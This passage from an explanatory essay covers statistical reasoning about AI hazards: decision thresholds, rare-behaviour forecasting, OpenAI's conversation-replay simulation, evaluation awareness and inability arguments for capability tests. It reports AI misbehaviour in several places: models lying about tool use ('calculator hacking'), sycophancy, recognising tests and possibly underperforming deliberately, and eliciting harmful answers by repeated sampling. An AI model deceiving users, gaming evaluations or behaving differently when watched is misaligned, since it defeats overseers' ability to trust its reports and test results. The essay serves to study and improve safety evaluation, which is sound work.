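| Failed replication with 60% power | 0.42 | 4.5% | Whether the repeat used the same version and conditions |
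| Innocent explanation of an anomaly | 0.33 | 25% goes back to 10% | Whether the explanation fits better than the hazard |

A reproduced demonstration ranks first because few things except the hazard could produce it. If the procedure has a 1% chance of yielding such a finding from a model without the ability, Kaur puts the likelihood ratio at 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100. But if the claim is about how often the system misbehaves in ordinary use, one documented incident involving an ordinary user may be better evidence than a hundred successes by testers trying to provoke misbehavior.

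An anomaly is weak evidence when many people are looking. A service with hundreds of millions of users will produce alarming screenshots every week whether or not it has a serious hazard, so one more hardly changes the odds that the hazard exists. An anomaly in a small planned test is stronger evidence, because a harmless system would have had few chances to produce it.

The unease that OpenAI's in-house experts felt about the sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example of a suspicion without details. How much weight it deserved before the outcome was known depends on how often the same people had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, and the lack of such track records is the first problem in weighing testimony from insiders in general.

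A failed replication rarely returns a claim to its original probability. Suppose a positive test has raised the probability from 10% to 57%, and a second team then runs a test with 60% power and finds nothing. The probability drops to 36%, still well above the original 10%. An innocent explanation can at best cancel the anomaly it explains, so it can't push the probability below what it was before anyone noticed the anomaly. This is why the table's last row sits below the failed replication even though its ratio is slightly stronger.

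People can multiply the ratios only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If an expert is suspicious *because of* the anomaly, the combined ratio is about 3, and multiplying to get 6 would count the anomaly twice.

### The burden of proof as a decision

How sure anyone needs to be about a system's safety depends on what they plan to do and the consequences of being wrong. Critics often say that a company should prove its system safe, and companies often say that critics should prove it dangerous. Both demands treat proof as a fixed standard, and the evidence alone doesn't determine who has to prove what.

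Let *P* be the probability that the hazard is real, *L* the expected loss if it is, *C* the cost of acting, and *e* the fraction of the loss that acting would avert. Acting averts a loss of *P* × *e* × *L* on average, so acting is worthwhile when *P* is greater than *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

Doctors have used this kind of reasoning for decades to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula of the same form, which divides the harm of the treatment by its effectiveness times the harm of the disease.

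Suppose a hazard in a hosted AI service would cause a loss of $1 billion if it were real:

| Action | Cost | Share of loss averted | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a filter for one topic | $1 million | 20% | 0.5% |
| Limit the feature to vetted customers | $10 million | 50% | 2% |
| Withdraw the service | $200 million | 90% | 22% |

One clean test leaves the probability at 4.5%, which is high enough to make limiting the feature worthwhile but not withdrawing the service. A positive test puts it at 57%, which makes withdrawal worthwhile too. After five clean tests, neither measure is worthwhile if the tests are independent, but if they share the 30% blind spot, the probability stays above 2% and limiting the feature is still worthwhile.

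Withdrawing an open-weight model has an *e* close to zero because copies remain. If withdrawal averted only 1% of the loss at the same cost, the threshold would be 2,000%, so even certainty wouldn't justify withdrawing the model.

The formula also helps explain why each side thinks the burden belongs to the other. Suppose the company pays the whole $10 million for the restriction but would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion loss. The company's threshold is then 20%, while the threshold for society as a whole is 2%. If the probability is 10%, the company and a regulator can honestly disagree, because the restriction isn't worth it for the company but is for society. Values also differ, and Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for how much a decision-maker minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. Doubling that weight doubles the threshold.

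More testing is useful only if it could change the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. In the AI example, someone at 10% who is considering the restriction would impose it whatever the result of the test with 60% power, because even a clean result leaves the probability at 4.5%. A test with 95% power could lower the probability to 0.6% and so change the decision.

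Kaur applies the same reasoning to release decisions. A regulator who thinks that launching an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs clean results with a combined likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. Six independent tests, each with 60% power, would be enough. If the tests share the 30% blind spot, the ratio never falls below 0.3, however many tests are run.

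*C* should include the harm from false alarms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. An unnecessary withdrawal will also make people slower to believe the next warning.

### Very large losses

The obvious objection is that *L* has no upper limit. Someone who thinks a model might end civilisation can put the loss at a billion billion dollars. An action that costs $1 billion and averts a tenth of that loss is then worthwhile if the probability is above one in a hundred million. No evidence could show that the probability is lower than that, so the formula seems to justify almost any action if the story behind it is frightening enough. Philosophers call this argument Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises something so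 enormous in return that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying.

Part of the answer is that *L* is the average loss if the hazard is real, and the worst imaginable outcome is only one of the outcomes averaged. If a real hazard would end civilisation one time in a million, *L* falls to a trillion dollars and the threshold rises to 1%. The one in a million is a guess, but the speaker now has to explain how the system's property would lead to the disaster, and other people can examine each step.

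Acting can also risk enormous speculative losses. Withdrawing a model might delay a vaccine or send its users to a more reckless company, and an opponent of withdrawal could imagine a way for either to end civilisation. Anyone who counts speculative losses on one side has to count them on the other. The two sides don't necessarily cancel out, but the formula's result then depends mostly on the guesses people put into it.

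Some people ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This avoids Pascal's mugging but is hard to apply consistently, because a thousand separate one-in-a-million dangers add up to about one in a thousand. A better rule is to count a hazard's probability only if there is some positive evidence for that particular hazard. "Nobody can rule it out" does not qualify, because it would be equally true of a harmless system and so has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

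These replies work against large losses that are only imagined, but some large losses are well documented. Pandemics have happened many times. Suppose one would cost $10 trillion, and a model that could help build a biological weapon would have a 10% chance of causing one. *L* is then $1 trillion. A restriction that costs $100 million and averts half the loss is worthwhile if the probability that the model could help build such a weapon is above 0.02%. The 0.15% left by five independent clean tests is more than seven times that. A developer facing a hazard of this size may therefore have good reason to keep its safeguards on even after every test comes back clean.

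## Predicting rare behaviour from limited tests

When a test finds nothing, the number of trials determines how common the behaviour could still be. The standard shortcut is the rule of three. If the behaviour never occurs in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

To derive the rule, let *p* be the chance that the behaviour occurs in one trial. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The ceiling is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

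> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small.

Suppose evaluators send a model 10,000 messages and get no harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.03%, which would produce 300,000 harmful answers in a billion messages. The true number may be zero, since 0.03% is only an upper limit. Lowering that limit to one in ten million would take 30 million messages with no harmful answers. How likely the true rate is to be near the limit depends on how plausible such a rate was before the test.

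The rule holds only if the trials are independent. Kaur's 520 grouped prompts were equivalent to about 153 independent ones, so the ceiling is 2% rather than 0.6%. The test messages must also have the same mix as messages in real use, because 10,000 clean answers to exam questions reveal little about how a model treats someone in distress. The rule also requires the grader, now usually another AI model, to recognise every bad answer. If it catches only half of them, the ceiling doubles.

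### Asking the same question again

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Many safety tests miss this because they take only one answer to each question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open-weight models, without any tricks to get round refusals. For each request, they first took one answer, choosing the most likely word at each step, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

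| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge classified answers as harmful or harmless, and even rare mistakes matter when each request is tried 10,000 times. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit for about 63% of requests. The actual judge must have wrongly flagged Olmo's answers less often than that, or Olmo would have scored higher, but some of the other models' hits may still be mistakes.

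Ten thousand answers per question is too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to get similar estimates from 500 or 1,000. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten. Five hundred tries with the unsafe version yield about 50 harmful answers. If the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely than the real model to give each of these answers, each counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The 50 then count as 0.05, and 0.05 in 500 tries is one in 10,000, the real model's rate. In practice, the ratio differs between answers, so each gets its own weight.

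This method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model. It also measures the risk of only one question. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude, so a developer also needs to know about the questions nobody has tested.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three treats all clean trials alike, although some come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict what will happen with many more queries. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

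They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. From these probabilities they define several measures of risk for a launch with *n* queries:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries. It shows how well the most effective attempt works.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
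- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of getting at least one bad answer when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, because small chances add up over many queries.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs such as the worst flood in a century. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as that score increases, once scores are high enough. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries the launched model will receive.

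In an invented case, the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight line on this scale means it shrinks by a third again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Even if the test produced no harmful answers, the worst of 10,000 queries should therefore draw one about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

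To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured how likely a model was to produce a specific sentence of harmful instructions, because they could calculate this without generating thousands of answers. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training.

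When the method forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the worst-query settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Its tendency to overestimate is helpful because underestimates are the more dangerous mistake.

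The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which is much worse than one would expect from the 72%. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average. In most of these misses, the forecast and the actual probability were both tiny, since the average absolute error stayed below two percentage points. But over a billion messages, the difference between two tiny probabilities can amount to thousands of bad answers.

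One fixed sentence is also a narrow measure of dangerous help, which can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

This is early work on models from 2024. The launches it simulated were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and the queries in both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or people who find new uses for it.

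### When the worst cases are of a different kind

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined why the forecast goes wrong. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes it too high. The forecast is too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks, because the line then describes only the ordinary inputs. For example, a tester who has seen a thousand clumsy attempts to get round a model's refusals can estimate how well the best of a million clumsy attempts would work, but not how well a skilled attempt would.

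They tried the forecast on real user messages marked as toxic, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested. In one of the worse cases, a forecast for 2,050 messages based on 250 was about 60 times too low. This is stronger evidence about real use than the 34% figure from Jones and colleagues, whose queries all came from one generator. However, an offensive first word is a much milder problem than weapons instructions.

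Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself to reduce the gap between forecast and outcome. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. The training needs a safeguard, however, because a model can also become more predictable by behaving badly more consistently. When they removed the safeguard, the forecasts still improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

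In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour in stages instead. They generate random prompts, keep those with the worst results, make variations that are at least as bad, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth each time, the prompts left after three rounds represent the worst one in a thousand. The method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it, and as few as 200 evaluations can be enough. The team tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The resulting probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts the method generates, and the team warns against reading them as rates in real use.

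### Replaying real conversations

A company with a popular chatbot can also make its tests resemble real use by reusing real conversations. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in real use. After the launch, the team checks the forecast by applying the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

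The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four launches between August 2025 and March 2026, including both the old conversations the team replayed and the later ones it used to check the forecasts. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to claiming that a task is finished when it isn't. All the conversations come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software.

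The main test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two errors in the figures it used for comparison. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, and the paper reports the corrected results.

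### What the simulation got right and wrong

The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly, was right for 7 (54%). Thirteen cases is a small sample, and two of the three launches were already over when the team studied them. Three of the usual test's six misses were in one category, extremism, where it had never recorded an unsafe answer and so predicted no change each time. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

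Predicting the rates was harder. OpenAI reports that its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is good for events this rare. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation's forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, about what chance would give, and their average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

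| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate 21 times too low, and it forecast a fall when the rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

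They point out that the simulation did better where it mattered, beating the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But an assumption of no change is bound to do badly when rates change a lot, so it would be worrying if the simulation hadn't beaten it. Nobody knows before a launch which rates will change, so a developer looking at a forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking could not have known that this was the one to distrust.

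There is fairly convincing evidence that the worst errors came from the replay itself rather than from changes in what users were asking. The team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates, so any mismatch had to come from the replay. The team estimates that with a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. It says it has since fixed the likely main cause, a difference between how the simulation and the real service generated replies. The next set of registered forecasts will test that fix better than the old data.

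Tool use is harder to replay because a model that edits files or sends network requests changes the systems it acts on, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the team had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. With the imitator given access to the original files and records of past tool use, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%; guessing would give 50%. Realistic simulation matters for internal launches, where agents often have more access than a public chatbot.

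Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to notice a large problem in a chatbot, but it's unclear how well old ChatGPT conversations would work for testing another company's models.

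### The search for new misbehaviour

The 20 tracked behaviours were ones people had already thought of. For unforeseen ones, the team registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT messages. The team then audited about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks after release and found no new kind.

The threshold of 0.00286% is higher than the rule of three would give, which is about 0.0004% for 700,000 trials with no events. It is higher because the team assumed only that the audit would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% should appear about 20 times in 700,000 messages, and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new kinds of behaviour, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

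If the assumptions hold, the result rules out a new kind of misalignment that occurs more than once in about 35,000 messages, which is a meaningful finding for a service this large. But a behaviour just below that threshold could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion messages. The behaviour in the made-up claim about GPT-5.4 and hacking instructions, at once per ten million messages, would be nearly 300 times rarer than the threshold. The search also covered only misalignment, so it wasn't designed to find new kinds of dangerous help that users ask for. It left out Temporary Chats, which people have an obvious reason to use if they want to hide what they are doing.

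The weakest assumption is that the audit finds every new behaviour that appears ten times. The evidence is a single case in which the team ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, which OpenAI hadn't known about when it launched that model. Calculator hacking was fairly common and easy to describe. An audit that finds it could still miss a subtler behaviour, such as giving slightly worse advice to one group of users, and auditing more conversations wouldn't help.

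Before a launch, the number of conversations a team can replay limits how rare a behaviour it can detect. OpenAI's floor of about one in 200,000 messages matches the roughly 200,000 conversations it sampled from each earlier launch. A behaviour at that rate would turn up about once on average in such a sample, with a 37% chance of not turning up at all. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. They suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, much as in importance sampling. That wouldn't help if the danger came from a new feature that no past conversation contains.

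### Tests that models recognise

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure this in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how others oversee or score it. The scheming tests below measure whether a model will deceive or sabotage, the reward-hacking tests measure whether it will cheat for a better score, and SWE-Bench measures how well it can program.

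| | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

By all three measures, the simulation looks much more like real use than the older tests do. The first row is the most striking, but also the easiest to overinterpret. It shows that a model can identify a test when asked, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. This doesn't establish that the model notices tests unprompted, or that it would behave differently if it did. On SWE-Bench, the separate copy recognised every test, but the model's own reasoning never mentioned an alignment test.

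The 26.8% figure combines 15 sets of scheming tests, but one set, "Sabotage safety eval", supplied more than half the samples and nearly all the mentions. The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in about 44% of that set's samples and in none of the samples from eight other sets. Some tests are much easier to recognise than others, so the figure doesn't show that models recognise a quarter of all alignment tests. Developers could publish the rate of such mentions for each test alongside its result.

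When a model recognises a test, a clean result is weaker evidence about ordinary use than it once seemed. AI monitors that read the model's reasoning judged that awareness of being tested influenced its decisions far more in the scheming tests than in real use, where it had almost no effect. A model that behaves well when it mentions the test may not behave well otherwise. Bad behaviour in a recognised test still shows that the model will behave that way under some conditions, but the rate in real use may be higher or lower. These findings come from one model, so they don't show how much earlier models noticed. They also depend on the model writing down what it has noticed, which future models may do less often.

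Developers can't simply replace the older tests with replayed conversations. Very few ChatGPT users give the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, so even a million replayed conversations would provide little evidence of whether it would do so. An artificial test can create that situation a thousand times in an afternoon, but the model may detect that the test is artificial.

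## Capability tests and what a failure to find proves

Capability tests measure what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do in replayed conversations. Developers set the model difficult tasks and try to get its best performance. For a few years, they reasoned that a model that failed these tests lacked the dangerous ability and could therefore be launched. Researchers call this an inability argument. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports the view of Lawrence Chan of METR that companies implicitly rely on this argument when they cite low scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The argument is plausible, since a model that does badly on a biology quiz probably won't be much help with a biological weapon.

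It needs four premises, though:

1. The test tasks stand for the real harm.
2. The testers got close to the best performance that anyone could get.
3. The model tried.
4. The score lies below a cut-off that somebody has justified.

If all four hold, a low score is good evidence of inability. If any of them fails, the model may still lack the ability, but the test hasn't shown that it does. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four hold.

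### Tasks that don't match the harm

Causing serious harm usually takes several steps, and most tests cover only one. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured three steps of chemical and biological misuse in 12 commercial models: how much the model knows, how well the service resists persistent requests, and how usable the answers are once that resistance fails. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and those that resisted well gave no less usable answers when they failed. The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so a reassuring score on one provides limited reassurance about the others. *FUSE* did not test long autonomous work or anything that happens in a laboratory.

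A mismatch between a test and real work doesn't always weaken the argument, because failing a test that is easier than the real task is strong evidence of inability. METR's programming tasks are mostly easier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself had pointed out: a computer can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. That may be a fair criticism of treating a high score as proof that a model can do a job. It applies less to a low score, because a model that can't do the tidy version of a task probably can't do the messy one either.

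The inability argument is weaker when the test is harder than causing the harm would be. For example, testers might ask a model to carry out a whole cyberattack alone, when a real criminal could take over wherever the model gets stuck. A model that failed this test every time could still do most of the criminal's work.

### The elicitation gap

Testers see only the best performance they managed to get from a model. The elicitation gap is the difference between that and the best anyone could get. To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks whether the model had enough tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, this process typically takes at least one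 or two weeks. But once a model is public, many more people can spend much longer trying to improve its performance.

Later work has often found abilities that earlier tests missed. Many months after GPT-3's release, researchers found that step-by-step prompting improved its reasoning. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one. Davidson and colleagues found that further training can also add abilities at little cost. The simplest method is to keep trying. Angell and colleagues got harmful answers this way to many requests that had produced none on the first try.

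If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. How much this helps an attacker depends on the time and money needed to check each attempt. Software can test in seconds whether an attack program works, so a hacker can discard 99 failures. A bad laboratory protocol may waste weeks and expensive materials before anyone notices, so a model that is right 1% of the time is nearly useless for laboratory work.

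One sign that testers are close to a model's limit is that spending more no longer improves the results. METR measures this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human improve something by the same amount. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Humans spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 per run, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons were at most $3,300, so with larger budgets humans achieved more for the same money. If a model's results level off before the budget runs out, spending more on the same set-up probably won't reveal much more, though a better scaffold might.

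### Effort and cut-offs

If a model didn't try on a test, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. This usually happens because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may score near zero on a weapons test because it declines to answer. Testers can address this by using a version without the refusal training. A model that recognised the test could also underperform deliberately, and its score would then understate its ability.

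The last premise concerns the cut-off. METR's main measure, the time horizon, shows how much depends on it. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a given rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a success rate of 50%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* adds that at 80% the horizon was just 27 minutes. Both figures come from a logistic curve, which has this form if length is on a logarithmic scale:

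> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a *b* of about 0.58, which is a gentle slope. Extending the curve to a 10% success rate gives a horizon of roughly 200 hours, but that estimate can't be trusted, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The 10% level still matters for an attacker who can easily retry, and a cut-off at 80% would understate what they could do.

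The score may also be inaccurate. Jin and colleagues used an AI judge to rate how harmful the models' answers were and had three experts rate a sample. The judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts did but scored them 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. A cut-off of 50 on the judge's scale would therefore be nearer 32 on the experts'. For this reason, they use the judge to compare models, not to measure absolute risk.

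### Greenblatt's 35%

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought it plausible that three models already in public use, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could substantially help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. If so, each had crossed a capability threshold in its own developer's policy without the safeguards the policy called for. He thought a well-elicited o3 was probably below the threshold, with perhaps a 35% chance of being above it. He added that he wasn't an expert in some of the relevant fields and that much of his understanding was second-hand.

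He gave two main reasons: these models did better than expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which he considered perhaps the best test of the ability that matters most, and no public and transparent test ruled the danger out. Only the first is positive evidence. The lack of such a test is equally likely whether or not o3 is dangerous, so it doesn't change the probability, although it is a good reason to criticize the company. The virology result deserves some weight, but it concerns only the knowledge step of the path that Jin and colleagues describe. A model that can answer hard questions about laboratory work may still be unable to guide an amateur through it.

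Greenblatt thought the existing test that came closest to settling the matter was Anthropic's uplift trial, in which people drafted a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic had used the results to conclude that Sonnet 4 was below its threshold. Greenblatt's objections match the premises above. Anthropic hadn't explained publicly why it chose its cut-off, or why low scores would rule out the most worrying routes to a weapon. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether it had elicited the model's capabilities well and trained the participants to use it. The trial hadn't covered o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. He wanted independent experts to see such tests in full and publish how uncertain they were.

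One reader replied that companies had set their thresholds high for good reason, and that their claims lacked support mostly because of failings in the tests. This reasonably answers the second reason but doesn't address the first. The same reader was puzzled that Anthropic could rule out the danger for Sonnet 4 but not for Claude Opus 4. Another reader cited a study in which experts and expert forecasters thought that current virology scores meant a substantially higher risk of a human-caused epidemic. They were interpreting the virology scores Greenblatt was already using, so their forecasts aren't independent evidence.

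### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported more direct evidence from a randomised trial of 153 novices doing practical biology. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The groups were about equal in size, so this is a difference of roughly four people versus five.

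The AI didn't appear to help, but there were only nine completions. If it had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant difference. The actual counts are about 2.6 times as likely if the AI had no effect as if it doubled the rate, just short of the ratio of 3 conventionally treated as substantial evidence.

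After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also estimated that novices with AI succeeded at 1.4 times the rate of those without it. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat lowered the novices' success rate or more than doubled it. As a ratio, 1.4 is about midway between 1 (no effect) and 2 (doubled), since 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2, so the estimate is hardly better evidence for one than the other. It used more of the data than the nine completions, but analyses chosen after the results are known deserve some suspicion.

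Suppose that OpenAI's threshold meant doubling a novice's chance of completing such work, and that o3 was typical of the models in the trial. The completion counts would then lower Greenblatt's 35% to about 17%, while the later estimate would leave it nearly unchanged. OpenAI doesn't define its threshold that way, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how much the trial should change anyone's view. The trial makes very large uplift for novices look unlikely, but modest uplift remains possible.

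The trial's participants were novices, so it is a fair test of the danger from beginners but a poor guide to what the same model could do for people who have some laboratory training or are better at getting help from an AI. It also provides little evidence about newer models.

### From "it can't" to "we can't rule it out"

By the time the trial appeared, the leading companies had already stopped arguing that their models were safe to launch because they lacked dangerous biological abilities. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have such abilities, enough to substantially help extremists but not states. The companies now based their case for launching on filters that block dangerous answers and security that protects the model weights from theft.

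Before OpenAI released its first agents, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Transformer that he expected inability arguments to fail within a year. Models were already doing well on new tests soon after they appeared. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine, appeared in 2023, and models matched human performance on it within a year. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the 79% scored by experts with internet access. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it removes the earlier reason for thinking the model safe, which was that it failed such tests. Chan expected the argument to become that a model can't do harm *while people are watching it closely*, and said that the field was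 "not at all" ready to test that.

When a company says it "cannot rule out" that its model has a dangerous ability, the model may have done alarmingly well on the tests, or the tests may have become too easy to separate a dangerous model from a merely good one. The statement is still some evidence of the ability if the company has run the tests and would have preferred a clean result. For example, if a company would make the statement about 90% of models that have the ability and 30% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a 10% probability that the model has the ability rises to 25%.

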